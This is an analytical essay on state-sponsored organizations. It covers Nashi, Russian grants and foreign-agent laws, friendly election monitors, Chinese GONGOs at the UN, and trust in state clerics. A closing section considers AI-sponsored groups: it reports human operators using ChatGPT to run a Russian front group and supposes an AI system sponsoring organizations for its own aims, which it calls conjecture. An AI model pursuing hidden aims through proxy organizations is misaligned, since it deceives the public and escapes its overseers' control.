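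By then Nashi had failed at its main task. Tens of thousands of people had protested in Moscow in December 2011 against fraud in the parliamentary election. Nashi brought supporters to rival rallies, but it could not keep the opposition off the streets. The analyst Alexei Makarkin said it had two goals, controlling the street and cutting young people off from the opposition, and had achieved neither (Johnson's Russia List's *Pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi to be revamped*). In terms of Granovetter's model, Nashi had recruited the wrong people, because the protests began among educated Muscovites, to whom its free trips to Moscow offered little.

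Surkov lost his Kremlin post that same month, and Yakemenko left the federal youth agency in June 2012. The new Kremlin overseer, Vyacheslav Volodin, preferred the ruling party's youth wing to Nashi. Nashi broke up into separate projects in early 2013, but it is hard to tell how much this was due to its own failure and how much to the loss of its patrons.

The Moscow Times (2014) quoted Makarkin as saying that youth policy had become more direct and much less ambitious. It stayed direct but later became more ambitious again. In July 2022 Putin signed a law creating a single movement for children and young people, now called the Movement of the First. Members of parliament had introduced the bill on the centenary of the Soviet Pioneers. Putin chairs the movement's supervisory board, and unlike Nashi, it makes no pretence of independence. Children can join from the age of six, usually through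 a branch at their school. Membership is voluntary, but a child whose teacher runs the branch may find it awkward to refuse, so enrolment is a poor measure of loyalty.

The state also gives young people money directly. In 2026 more than 3,000 youth projects shared 2.4 billion roubles, according to ПРАЙМ's *Молодежные проекты получили гранты на 2,4 миллиарда рублей в 2026 году* (2026). That averages less than 800,000 roubles per project. The grants let officials support thousands of activists without answering for what a single movement does.

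### The presidential grants

The Kremlin began a national grant competition for NGOs in 2006, as some foreign donors were leaving. Two women's organizations in Tver, for instance, had lost their American and Soros funding in 2004. In 2007 the state awarded 1.25 billion roubles to 1,225 groups through the competition. Several state-approved organizations distributed the money until 2017, when a single Presidential Grants Fund took over. That year about 3,200 groups won about 6.7 billion roubles, and in 2018 about 3,600 won 7.8 billion.

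At least two outside experts score each application out of 100, using ten weighted criteria that include the importance of the problem, the realism of the budget and the applicant's experience. A council of experts reviews the ranking. A coordinating committee chaired by Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of Putin's administration, then sets the passing score and approves the winners. In the second round of 2026 the committee chose 1,426 winners from 10,222 applications, about one in seven, and gave them 4.28 billion roubles (Life.ru's *Более 1000 проектов получат 4,3 млрд рублей от Фонда президентских грантов* (2026)). The average grant was 3 million roubles.

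The fund's director, Anton Dolgov, says it looks for people who are already doing something and supports them, rather than telling people what to do (Rostovtsev, 2026, *Поддержка неравнодушных*). The scoring makes this plausible for a hospice or a village museum, but the Kremlin still makes the final decision on anything it considers political.

Most grant winners are uncontroversial. Hemment notes that early grants went mainly to pro-Kremlin organizations such as Nashi or to apolitical welfare and cultural groups. The 2026 round funded social, humanitarian, cultural and patriotic projects, according to Овчинников's *Более 1,4 тысячи проектов получили поддержку по итогам конкурса президентских грантов* (2026). In *Two for One* (2020), Christian Fröhlich and Yulia Skokova conclude that the grants serve both to provide welfare and to make the regime look legitimate.

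Some independent groups also won grants. From 2013 part of the money was set aside for human rights work, and Pamfilova, whom Nashi had helped drive from an earlier post, ran the organization that distributed it. The Moscow Helsinki Group, Russia's oldest human rights organization, gave up foreign funding in 2012 and later received presidential grants, but it continued to criticize the government.

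The effect of grants on the average recipient is harder to determine. Groups that intend to criticize the government may never apply, so recipients that avoid criticism may have done so before they were funded. A fairer test compares applicants that scored just above the passing mark with those just below it, since they should be very similar. If the funded groups then became more cautious than the unfunded ones, the grants would be the likely reason.

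### The foreign-agent law

Pressure on foreign funding began with a law that took effect in April 2006. According to The New York Review of Books, the law required a government agency to re-register all of Russia's reported 450,000 NGOs and let officials attend their events and demand their documents.

Russia passed its foreign-agent law in July 2012, after protests the previous winter and Putin's return to the presidency. The law applied to NGOs that received any foreign money and took part in "political activity", which included trying to influence public opinion about government policy. In Russian, "foreign agent" suggests a spy, so almost no NGO registered voluntarily. In 2014 the Justice Ministry gained the power to list groups without their consent.

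Parliament extended the foreign-agent law to foreign-funded media in 2017 and to individuals in 2019 and 2020. A new version, in force since December 2022, no longer requires foreign money. It applies to a person who is under "foreign influence", which can mean persuasion, and who does one of several listed activities, including publishing material for the general public.

| Clause | Law of 2012 | Rules in late 2026 |
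|---|---|---|
| Who can be listed | Registered NGOs | Organizations, media, informal groups and individuals |
| Foreign link | Money or property, in any amount | Any support or "influence" |
| Activity | "Political activity" | Political activity, publishing and several others |
| Labelling | On the group's publications | On almost everything a listed person or group publishes, including social media posts |
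| Reporting | Activities twice a year, spending every quarter, yearly audit | Similar reports, plus a notice even when nothing has changed |
| Other restrictions | Few | No public office, state funding, teaching of children in state schools or advertising income |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 500,000 roubles for a group, and up to two years in prison for deliberate evasion | Higher fines in some cases, and prosecution after a single earlier penalty |

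Officials said the 2012 law only gave the public information and drew a weak comparison to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The American law covers people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, whereas the Russian law treated a foreign grant as proof of foreign control.

Putin signed the newest amendments in June 2026. Banks and government offices must now answer the Justice Ministry's questions about a foreign agent's finances within three days, and the ministry can also ask about people it has not yet listed. Volodin, now speaker of parliament, said the aim was to protect the country's sovereignty from people who had betrayed it (Zamakhina, 2026, *Путин ужесточил контроль за иностранными агентами*). Since 1 September, foreign agents have also been unable to place or carry public-service advertising. Anyone whose request to leave the register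 fails must generally wait a year before trying again (Kashevarova, *Госдума приняла закон об усиленном контроле за иноагентами*).

Russia's register of foreign agents passed 1,000 names in 2025, including those the Justice Ministry had since removed. Updates add a few names at a time. One reported by Radio Svoboda, in *Минюст России обновил реестр "иностранных агентов"*, added four people and one media outlet. Weekly updates of that size would bring the total to an estimated 1,300 by the end of 2026.

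### Undesirable organizations and the Strasbourg court

A May 2015 law aimed at donors allows the Prosecutor General's office to declare a foreign or international organization "undesirable", without court approval, if it threatens Russia's constitutional order, defence or security. The organization must then stop working in Russia. Russians who take part in its activities or send it money risk fines and then prison, and organizers face up to six years. The first organization listed was the National Endowment for Democracy, which Naím had defended eight years earlier. By 2025 the list had more than 200 entries, including foundations, universities and news outlets.

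In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the foreign-agent law violated freedom of association, in a case brought by the environmental group Ecodefence and 72 other NGOs. The court found the law's terms too vague and its burdens and penalties out of proportion to any need for transparency. It also rejected the idea that NGOs could replace foreign money with state grants, because groups that monitor the government need several sources of funding. In 2024 the court also ruled against the expanded foreign-agent law and the law on undesirable organizations. Russia left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in March 2022 and has ignored these rulings.

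### What the rivals did and what the courts did

Grants and penalties both pushed groups to give up foreign money and avoid politics. A charity that did so stayed off the foreign-agent register and could compete for state funds. A listed group risked fines, lost partners who feared the label, and, under the 2022 law, could not receive state money. Human Rights Watch counted at least 30 groups that had closed by the end of the 2010s rather than accept the label.

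Prosecution caused most of the harm to the best-known organizations, and neither Memorial nor the Moscow Helsinki Group closed because its members had left for a state-sponsored rival. In December 2021 courts ordered the closure of two bodies of Memorial, which documented Soviet repression and current abuses. The case against the larger body rested on its failure to label its material as coming from a foreign agent. The Moscow Helsinki Group had stayed off the foreign-agent register by giving up foreign money, but a court dissolved it in January 2023 on the ground that it had worked outside the region where it was registered.

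Opposition politics followed a similar course. Nashi did not stop Navalny from building a network of regional offices. According to a Moscow Times (2019) opinion article, joining one was a sure way to get into trouble with the police. In June 2021, a court banned the network as extremist.

Sponsored organizations probably had more influence where prosecutors had less reason to act. A young person in Tver who wanted to run a project, or a charity that had lost its American grant, could get official support but had few alternatives. It is uncertain how many of them would otherwise have joined or formed independent groups, partly because foreign donors had begun to leave before the Kremlin offered its own money.

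## Friendly election monitors and state-run NGOs abroad since 2000

Since 2000, authoritarian governments have invited friendly election observers and sent state-run NGOs to the United Nations to contradict foreign organizations that report on their elections and human rights records. They cannot close these foreign organizations the way Russian courts closed Memorial.

### Two verdicts on Azerbaijan

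Election observers need an invitation well before polling day and access to every stage of the process, according to ACE Project's *Election Observation*, part of an online guide to running elections. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) says the best missions follow the election from voter registration to the count and visit many polling stations. They may also run a parallel count, adding up results from a sample of stations to check the official total. They usually publish a preliminary verdict soon after the vote and a full report later.

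Low-quality monitors, often called zombie monitors, are international observer groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They may send only a few people, just for election day. Some have praised an election before the polls closed, and most publish no final report.

Azerbaijan's early parliamentary election of 9 February 2020 attracted both kinds. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which Azerbaijan and Russia both belong, opened its mission on 6 January with 12 core staff and about 25 local employees, according to Azernews' *OSCE/ODIHR to unveil initial assessment of parliamentary elections in Azerbaijan* (2020). The OSCE's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2020) found that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition, despite the large number of candidates. In its 42-page final report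 that July, the OSCE made 31 recommendations and added that serious procedural violations during the count raised doubts about whether the results were honest.

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, published a 10-page report that called the same election competitive, open and free. Praise also came from beyond Russia's allies. Observers from GUAM, a regional organization made up of Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova, said the vote had even met the OSCE's standards. *Problematic International Observation of the Azerbaijani 2020 Parliamentary Elections*, published by EPDE, a network of European election-monitoring groups, adds that Azerbaijan's government often finds Western observers who will call its elections free and fair.

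A long report contains more details that other people can check, though it is not necessarily right. Voters may never check them, because friendly observers look much like the others. E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* notes that CIS observers usually claim to use the OSCE's methods. An OSCE interviewee joked that if OSCE observers started wearing special hats, CIS observers would have them by the next mission.

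### Which countries host friendly monitors

Sunn Bush and colleagues collected data on 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies, and identified 141 monitoring bodies. Low-quality monitors attended about 23 per cent of the elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable, so friendly monitors seem to have joined the critical ones more than replaced them.

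These figures depend on how one measures quality. The main test counted a body as low-quality if it had not signed a 2005 declaration of principles for election observers, a non-binding code with 54 signatories. This put 107 of the 141 bodies in the low-quality group, which is surely too many. The study's supplement, *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"*, lists the UN human rights office and the International Federation for Human Rights among them, and neither is likely to cover up a stolen election. But such mistakes probably affect the election figures less than the count of bodies, because the busiest low-quality monitor was the CIS, which attended 87 elections. A second test counted a body as low-quality if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages.

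Partial democracies hosted friendly monitors most often, and the overall link with democracy was weak. If governments invited these monitors mainly to cover up fraud, the least democratic countries should have hosted them most often. Ties to Russia predicted hosting better than democracy did under both tests. Using the first test, an otherwise average country had a 42 per cent chance of hosting a low-quality monitor if it exported nothing to Russia, and a 60 per cent chance if a quarter of its exports went there. Ties to China made no detectable difference.

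Membership in authoritarian regional organizations also mattered, though less clearly. The chance was about 58 per cent for a country whose fellow members averaged 0.2 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, and 37 per cent for one whose fellow members averaged 0.6. But this link was no longer statistically significant once the model included the number of organizations a country shared with Russia.

Russia began promoting friendly observers before the colour revolutions made the matter urgent. In 2002 the CIS adopted rules for observing elections, and a nominally independent NGO called CIS-EMO started up in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia. Its reports closely resembled those of the CIS. In 2018 people connected to the Russian government helped create another NGO, AFRIC, which observed elections in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique and Zimbabwe.

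All these findings are correlations. Countries that trade heavily with Russia often share its political history, and comparing countries within the same region only partly controls for this. The data also cannot show whether Russia pressed governments to invite its monitors or whether those governments copied a method that seemed useful.

### Do contradictory verdicts reduce protest?

Observers had already contradicted one another over Kazakhstan's 2004 election, which the OSCE and the Council of Europe criticized but the CIS did not (Daxecker and Schneider, *Election Monitoring*). In *Competing Verdicts* (2023), Morrison, Savun and colleagues asked whether such contradictions discourage protest. Their main sample was 328 internationally observed elections between 1990 and 2012 that decided who would govern in countries that were not liberal democracies. They took the observers' verdicts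 from news coverage, since few voters read the reports themselves, and counted protests, clashes and similar events in the month after each vote.

The model predicts about 12 such events after an otherwise average election that two missions condemned, and about two if one mission condemned it and the other approved it. Comparing each country only with itself reduces the estimated drop from 90 per cent to about 80.

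This is a surprisingly large effect for one favourable report, and it rests on few cases. Missions flatly disagreed in only 9 per cent of the elections that had more than one, or at most about 30 elections. A government that can attract friendly observers may also be better at preventing protest in other ways. Morrison and colleagues controlled for the quality of the election and earlier unrest and, in a further check, for censorship and repression, but they could not control for every difference between governments.

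In a December 2022 experiment in Turkey, 583 participants recruited through Facebook each read one of two randomly assigned accounts of an imaginary presidential election with a very close result. In the first, the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States both condemned the election. In the second, one organization condemned it and the other approved. People who read the second account thought better of the election and were less inclined to support protests. Only 14 per cent of participants supported Turkey's governing party, so the result applies mainly to people who lean towards the opposition, who are also the most likely to protest if the government claims victory.

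But both comparisons change two things at once, because a second mission that approves the election instead of condemning it adds praise and also removes one of the two critics. A government that invites a friendly monitor normally gains the praise but still faces the same criticism.

*Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt 2026) tests whether a government can restore confidence in an election after credible observers criticize it, either by attacking those observers or by citing praise from a friendly monitor. About 1,000 Kenyans considered an imaginary disputed election in Kenya, and on average neither response improved their opinion of it. In a similar exercise with about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials, both responses partly restored confidence. Attacking the observers also caused a backlash in the policies the officials recommended, but citing the friendly monitor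 did not.

The professionals may have been easier to sway because most of them presumably had to rely on what others told them, while Kenyans have their own experience of Kenyan elections. If the result holds outside an experiment, a friendly monitor may do more to protect a government's foreign aid than to reduce unrest at home.

### State-run NGOs at the United Nations

An NGO needs consultative status to speak at the Human Rights Council, the body of 47 states that meets in Geneva to discuss abuses. The status also lets the NGO enter UN buildings, hold events there and submit written statements, but not vote. The UN's Economic and Social Council grants the status on the advice of a committee of 19 member states.

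Viana David (2025) explains in *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations* that any question a committee member asks during a session postpones the application. China uses this tactic the most. It asked 747 questions between 2020 and 2024, and some applicants have waited more than six years. The United States and Britain have in turn used questions to delay Chinese applicants with links to the state. The government behind a state-run NGO can therefore delay that NGO's rivals, although the NGO itself cannot keep them out of the UN.

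In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined 106 NGOs with consultative status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. In 46 of them, senior staff also held government or Party posts. Ten received more than half their money from the state, and 53 publicly pledged loyalty to the Party.

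Viana David also counts 106 Chinese organizations but thinks nearly all of them are GONGOs. One of his indicators is whether an organization's statutes provide for a Party branch. Since the Party requires cells in many social organizations, this indicator may not distinguish a propaganda office from a charity that is obeying the rules. The ICIJ figure is therefore safer. Viana David works for the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva NGO that trains activists and has clashed with these groups.

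Any number of observers can report on an election, but the Human Rights Council has a limited number of speaking slots, so a GONGO that speaks there can both contradict independent NGOs and take a slot from one of them. The table gives ISHR's counts for Chinese groups that are, or appear to be, GONGOs.

| Occasion | Chinese GONGOs | All NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Statements at the Human Rights Council, 2018 | 5 | About 1 in 500 |
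| Statements at the Human Rights Council, 2024 | 82 | About 1 in 25 |
| Speaking slots when the Council adopted its review of China, 2019 | 6 | 10 |
| The same occasion in the next review, 2024 | 5 | 10 |
| Submissions on China to the UN committee on racial discrimination, 2018 | 4 | 21 |
| Submissions on China to the UN committee on economic and social rights, 2023 | 44 | 89 |
| Submissions on China to the UN committee on discrimination against women, 2023 | 41 | 82 |

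One statement in 25 is a small share, and India, Pakistan, Cuba, Iran and Israel also have GONGOs at the Council. The Chinese groups matter most when China is under discussion, because they then take up half or more of the time allotted to NGOs. ICIJ reviewed hundreds of statements by Chinese NGOs and found none that criticized China. Because the review used ISHR's data, it is not fully independent confirmation, but the UN publishes the statements and anyone can check them.

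NGO seats are also scarce. When the Council reviewed China's record on 23 January 2024, GONGO representatives took most of them, and most of the activists who had come to Geneva to follow the review queued for over an hour and could not get in. Two Tibetan activists reported that GONGO representatives had photographed them in the queue. Sophie Richardson, a former China director at Human Rights Watch, said that a man photographed her laptop screen and then her face during the session.

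That March, 15 activists arranged to meet the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, at ISHR's office because several no longer felt safe inside the UN complex. Minutes before he was due, four people who said they came from a Guangdong human rights association arrived uninvited. ISHR identified one of them as an academic who had spoken at the Council days earlier for the China Society for Human Rights Studies, the most active of the Chinese groups. She told ICIJ she could not remember whether she had gone to the office. The UN human rights office raised the incident with the Chinese government but left it out of the UN's annual report on reprisals, saying the evidence did not fully meet the standard for inclusion.

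A representative of the China Society told ICIJ, "We are simply an academic institution." The Chinese embassy in Washington did not directly answer questions about the use of NGOs and said China had contributed constructively to global human rights governance. A Chinese academic who attended the January review with the China Society wrote that "foreign anti-China" NGOs had fought over the seats and submitted false material.

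The statements may persuade few people. Two diplomats told ISHR anonymously that they found the Chinese groups easy to recognize and unconvincing. But the groups' speeches still use up speaking slots, and being photographed can frighten an activist with relatives in China.

According to the UN human rights office, participation by Chinese human rights defenders has fallen to a record low. State punishment probably explains more of this decline than the GONGOs do. In September 2013 Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli as she tried to fly to Geneva for training at ISHR. She fell seriously ill in detention and died the following March.

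The UN human rights office told ICIJ that it cannot sort authentic NGOs from inauthentic ones because doing so would be unworkable and open to abuse. The UN committee on NGOs would be an obvious body to apply such a test, but by ICIJ's count half of its members over the past decade have been authoritarian states.

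## Surveys and studies of trust in state clergy

Studies in the Middle East suggest that a state post does a cleric less harm than taking sides in politics. They tested the common assumption that believers see through clerics who work for the state, much as some diplomats in Geneva say they see through China's state-run NGOs. Earlier cases give that assumption mixed support, since parishioners deserted Russia's Renovationists but Poland's Patriot Priests kept their congregations.

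### Choosing between invented preachers

Williamson, Yildirim and colleagues (2022), in *Preaching Politics*, argue that people trust an expert less when they suspect an ulterior motive, so a preacher with known political views may seem to bend religion to fit those views. Some scholars had expected Muslims to mind this less than Christians do, because so much of Islamic teaching concerns law and government.

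Williamson and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented profiles with randomly assigned details. In December 2017 the polling company YouGov surveyed 12,025 Sunni Muslims online in eleven countries, including Egypt, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Each person saw two pairs of preachers, described by nine characteristics such as age, education, place of preaching and politics, and said which preacher in each pair they would trust more on religious matters. Because the details were random, preachers who supported the government were on average as old and as learned as those with no known position, so if people chose the supporters less often, it was because of their politics.

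| The preacher | Compared with one who | Change in chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Has memorized the Quran | Has not | +9.7 |
| Has a doctorate in Islamic law | Has no such degree | +9.3 |
| Has a bachelor's degree in Islamic law | Has no such degree | +5.5 |
| Criticizes the government | Has no known position | −2.4 |
| Supports the government | Has no known position | −3.2 |
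| Advocates armed resistance to the United States | Has no known position | −7.6 |
| Is close to the Salafis | Is an orthodox Sunni | −12 |
| Is close to the Muslim Brotherhood | Is an orthodox Sunni | −14 |

The average preacher wins half the time, so supporting the government would lower his chances from 50 per cent to about 47. Williamson and colleagues write that supporting or criticizing the government reduced a preacher's authority almost half as much as lacking a religious degree or not having memorized the Quran. That comparison is about right for a bachelor's degree, but memorizing the Quran raised authority three to four times as much as either political stance lowered it.

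The large penalties for Salafis and the Brotherhood may not be entirely political, because both labels also describe religious outlooks. Sufi preachers, who belong to Islam's mystical tradition, lost 15.8 points even though their label did not suggest politics.

Williamson and colleagues also compared people who shared a preacher's politics with people who did not. They counted self-described Islamists as sharing the politics of the Brotherhood and the Salafis.

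| The preacher | Penalty among people who agreed | Penalty among people who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | Too small to distinguish from zero | About 5 points |
| Criticizes the government | Too small to distinguish from zero | About 6 points |
| Is close to the Salafis | About 10 points | About 12 points |
| Is close to the Muslim Brotherhood | About 10 points | About 16 points |
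| Advocates armed resistance to the United States | About 4 points | About 10 points |

Even Islamists preferred a preacher without Islamist ties. Preachers' attitudes to the government, however, reduced their authority almost only among people who held the opposite view, which looks more like ordinary disagreement than a general dislike of political preachers. This is still a problem for a government, because it most needs its preachers to persuade its opponents.

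### Putting real names to statements

For a related study, *The New Guardians of Religion* (Yildirim 2019), YouGov asked 16,497 people in twelve countries, the same eleven plus Iran, about 82 real religious leaders. Both studies came out of the same research project and apparently used the same survey, so they don't independently confirm each other.

People under authoritarian rule may not admit what they think of a famous cleric, so Yildirim added an endorsement experiment to his direct questions about approval and trust. All respondents rated the same religious statements, on subjects such as democracy, violence and relations with the West. Some saw a statement on its own, while others saw it with a randomly chosen leader's name attached. If more people agree with a statement when it carries a leader's name, that leader presumably has some authority with them.

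State-affiliated clerics did better than Yildirim expected on all three measures. They had the most influence in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Iran and Jordan, where the state makes religion central to national identity. Many people said they approved of Islamist politicians when asked directly, but attaching those politicians' names to a statement usually made people less likely to agree with it.

Courtney Freer, who analysed the Gulf results for the project, found that closeness to the state helped clerics in Saudi Arabia but not in Qatar, although Wahhabism is influential in both. In Morocco the trusted figure was King Mohammed VI, who claims the title Commander of the Faithful. Moroccans can go to prison for insulting him, so their answers to direct questions are weak evidence about ordinary state clerics.

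Few respondents approved of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of Islamic State, when asked directly. Yet with the endorsement method, his name was among those that drew the most agreement with a statement in several countries. Yildirim takes this as a sign of hidden support, and notes that it was strong in countries that had sent many fighters to Syria. But some respondents may have doubted that al-Baghdadi made the statement and judged it only on its content. Since many other names lowered agreement, a name that respondents ignored could rank near the top.

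### A state post without a political side

Respondents in the conjoint experiment penalized preachers for known political positions, but none of the profiles described a preacher simply as a state employee. The closest attribute was the place of preaching. Preachers in state-regulated mosques did 3 points better than preachers on the internet, and those on government television did 1.5 points better, so official settings do not seem to have hurt them.

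State clerics also tend to have the qualifications that people value. If the effects in the experiment are additive, a doctorate and having memorized the Quran together add 19 points, while open support for the government subtracts only about 3. A government can therefore gain authority by hiring well-qualified scholars who already have it.

Yildirim concludes that state clerics keep their standing only while they appear nonpartisan. He reasonably infers this from the poor results of Islamist politicians, but he did not test it by presenting the same state cleric as partisan to some people and neutral to others. The Jordanian evidence is mixed. In 2016 the government began enforcing a single Friday sermon, and an activist and a journalist told one of the researchers that official preachers lost authority as a result. Yet Jordan was among the countries where Yildirim found state clerics most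 influential.

If the inference is right, a ruler benefits most from clerics who rarely mention him. Their silence makes the existing order seem normal and preserves their authority for emergencies, such as in 1990, when King Fahd needed a fatwa to justify the presence of foreign troops. Each such request probably uses up some of that authority.

State clerics may also look strong only because their rivals are weak. In *Preaching Politics*, 8 per cent of respondents said they ever turned to religious leaders for guidance on religious matters. Arab Barometer, a series of nationally representative surveys, found that trust in religious leaders fell between 2013 and 2019 in every country it covered in both years. In 2019, no more than 18 per cent of people in any country had "great" trust in them.

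Williamson and colleagues suggest that this could eventually make the region less religious. Arman Azedi's later analysis of Arab Barometer data found no steady regional decline in religiosity between 2010 and 2022, according to a summary in Religion Watch's *Trends among Arab Muslims point beyond revival versus secularization* (2025). The numbers of very religious and non-religious people both grew, while the number of moderately religious people fell. If state clerics appeal mainly to moderate believers, they could lose much of their audience through this shift even if nobody's opinion of them worsened.

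### Preachers outside the state system

For *Deadly Clerics* (2017), Richard Nielsen identified about 11,000 Arabic-speaking clerics with an internet presence and sampled 200 of them. More than half had a doctorate in the Islamic sciences, and about half had taught at a university. Such clerics mostly want academic careers, and the state controls most academic jobs in the Middle East.

Nielsen theorizes that blocked ambition pushes some clerics towards jihadism. Students without well-connected teachers struggle to find posts, and some clerics lose theirs, often through government repression. Nielsen found that clerics with jobs in state-dominated institutions were "extremely unlikely to preach violent jihad", while those outside these institutions were at greater risk of doing so.

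To identify the jihadists, Nielsen collected the clerics' fatwas, articles and books from the internet and reduced the words to their stems. A statistical model then scored how far each text expressed jihadist ideas, and he combined the scores for each cleric. In *Recognizing Jihadists from Their Writings*, he describes checking the results against the clerics' biographies, endorsements from people whose views were known, and other scholars' judgements. About 10 per cent of the clerics were jihadists, according to MIT News' *Why some Muslim clerics become jihadists*.

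Nielsen needed these checks because a scholar who writes a book refuting jihadists uses many of their words. The method also detects only what clerics publish. A state employee who privately sympathizes with jihadists has good reason to keep quiet, so the results cannot show that a salary changes anyone's beliefs, though a government may be satisfied with silence.

It is also hard to tell whether clerics' careers were blocked before they adopted radical views. Some clerics were radicals before they began to study, and universities may have rejected others because of their opinions. Nielsen examined fifteen clerics' lives to find out when and why they turned to jihadism, but he calls his evidence circumstantial. He told MIT News that only a minority of clerics fit his account.

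A preacher without a state salary has to win support from the public, including people who distrust official clerics. Nielsen's 2013 dissertation, *The Lonely Jihadist*, argues that jihadist views help because they show that the authorities have not co-opted the preacher. Someone with a state job could not safely express such views. In Saudi Arabia, the preachers of the Awakening also gained a large following by criticizing the government, so a preacher can demonstrate independence without calling for violence.

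*Networks, Careers, and Jihadist Ideology*, a chapter of Nielsen's book, reports that jihadist-leaning fatwas were popular with Salafi readers online. In the conjoint experiment, however, preachers lost 7.6 points for advocating armed resistance. These findings can both be true, because the experiment's figure is an average across thousands of people and an independent preacher can get by with the support of a small minority. The public as a whole may therefore trust state clerics more, while those clerics still fail to reach the people who worry the government most.

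### Al-Azhar after 2013

Al-Azhar had supported Egypt's rulers many times since the state took control of it in 1961. Bano argues in *At the Tipping Point?* that its support for Sisi did more damage than usual.

The violence was worse than under earlier governments, which had mostly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood's leaders and senior members. Many of the people killed at the Cairo protest camp in 2013 were not active members. Al-Azhar's scholars also defended the government more fiercely. Under Nasser their statements against the Brotherhood had been brief and half-hearted, whereas the former grand mufti Ali Gomaa, in a leaked speech, urged soldiers to shoot its members in the heart. Finally, al-Azhar agreed to remove subjects such as slavery and the historical tax on non-Muslims from its textbooks. Bano thinks this did the most serious damage, because al-Azhar's reputation depends on debating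 difficult parts of Islamic law.

More than 150 scholars abroad and in Egypt signed a petition that accused al-Tayeb of betraying his office. In Cairo in 2014, Bano interviewed teachers at two new religious schools, both founded by al-Azhar graduates or scholars who thought the institution had lost its original spirit. One teacher told her that for many Egyptians "Islam is al-Azhar", but it was now badly compromised.

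These critics are not typical Egyptians. People who set up a rival school probably already think the old one is failing, and the best-known signatory, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, had ties to the Brotherhood. Bano has no survey of public trust from before and after 2013, so she cannot show how far trust fell. Her argument fits the conjoint results, in which preachers lost authority by taking sides and gained it through religious learning. She acknowledges that al-Azhar later resisted Sisi over sermons and divorce, but points out that its leaders avoided criticizing him directly.

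### Fear, samples and behaviour

Survey experiments make it less risky to answer honestly, but they do not remove the risk. Someone who rejects a pro-government preacher in a conjoint experiment may have objected to the preacher's age or nationality, so the choice reveals little about that person's political views. But people who fear surveillance may still answer cautiously. In the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies' *Arab Opinion Index 2024-25*, which interviewed 40,130 people face to face in 15 countries, respondents rated citizens' ability to criticize their government at only 5.3 out of 10. *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region*, a report on the same survey, describes growing concern about censorship.

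The 2017 survey also missed everyone without internet access, then about half of Egyptians, and included too many men and graduates. Graduates and non-graduates mostly gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but even the non-graduates could read and get online. A new online survey would miss fewer people. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *Arab Opinion Index 2025* (2026), the share of Arabs who never use the internet fell from 55 per cent in its 2012–13 survey to 18 per cent in the latest one.

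Trusting a cleric is also different from doing what he asks. In *Clerics and Scriptures*, Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi (2017) had an Afghan cleric ask day labourers to donate to a hospital. Half gave when he wore ordinary clothes, and 83 per cent gave when he dressed as a cleric. But average donations did not rise, because most people then complied without much enthusiasm and gave the smallest amount possible. Condra and colleagues add that people with formal education seemed less receptive to his position as a cleric, so surveys with too many graduates may understate clerics' influence.

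### Preachers online

Online preaching has grown since 2017, but preachers with large audiences do not necessarily have much authority. In the conjoint experiment, a preacher gained only 1.6 points from having 500,000 followers. In the latest Arab Opinion Index, 41 per cent of social media users said they trusted the news and information on social media, a lower share than in the two previous surveys. But the question covered news and information in general, and people may trust a preacher they chose to follow much more.

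Official clerics can also become popular online. The Diplomat (2023) reports that Uzbekistan's best-known religious figures, some with large online audiences, owe their legitimacy to posts in state-affiliated institutions. But the Uzbek government regulates religious media, so these figures' popularity does not show that they would come out ahead if others could compete freely. The country's most popular Islamic YouTube channel, AzonTV, had 1.2 million subscribers before it changed its name in August 2023 and deleted its religious content without explanation.

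## Could AI-funded or AI-run organizations crowd out independent groups?

Governments, or people acting for them, sponsored almost all the official bodies described so far. AI could add new sponsors. An AI-sponsored organization is one founded, funded or managed by an AI system, a company that builds AI, or people who rely on AI for most of the group's work.

Investigators have described people using AI to help run front groups, and AI companies openly fund civil society. But there is no well-documented case of an AI system sponsoring a group to pursue its own aims, so this possibility remains conjecture.

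### People who use AI to run front groups

The Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said it had banned the accounts of Russian operators who appeared to control the centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited people in Latin America who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing they were working for Russians.

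Much of what the centre published appeared to be its employees' own research rather than AI output. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. By the definition above, the centre barely counts as AI-sponsored. It was a conventional front group whose managers used AI, and OpenAI itself noted that the operation closely resembled those of the years before AI.

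At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the second-highest level on a six-level impact scale and the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. The operators' own reports deserve less trust, since they had the same reason to exaggerate as the KGB officers who took credit for church elections. OpenAI checked some of their claims, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. But there is no evidence yet that the centre took staff, funding or readers from genuine research institutes.

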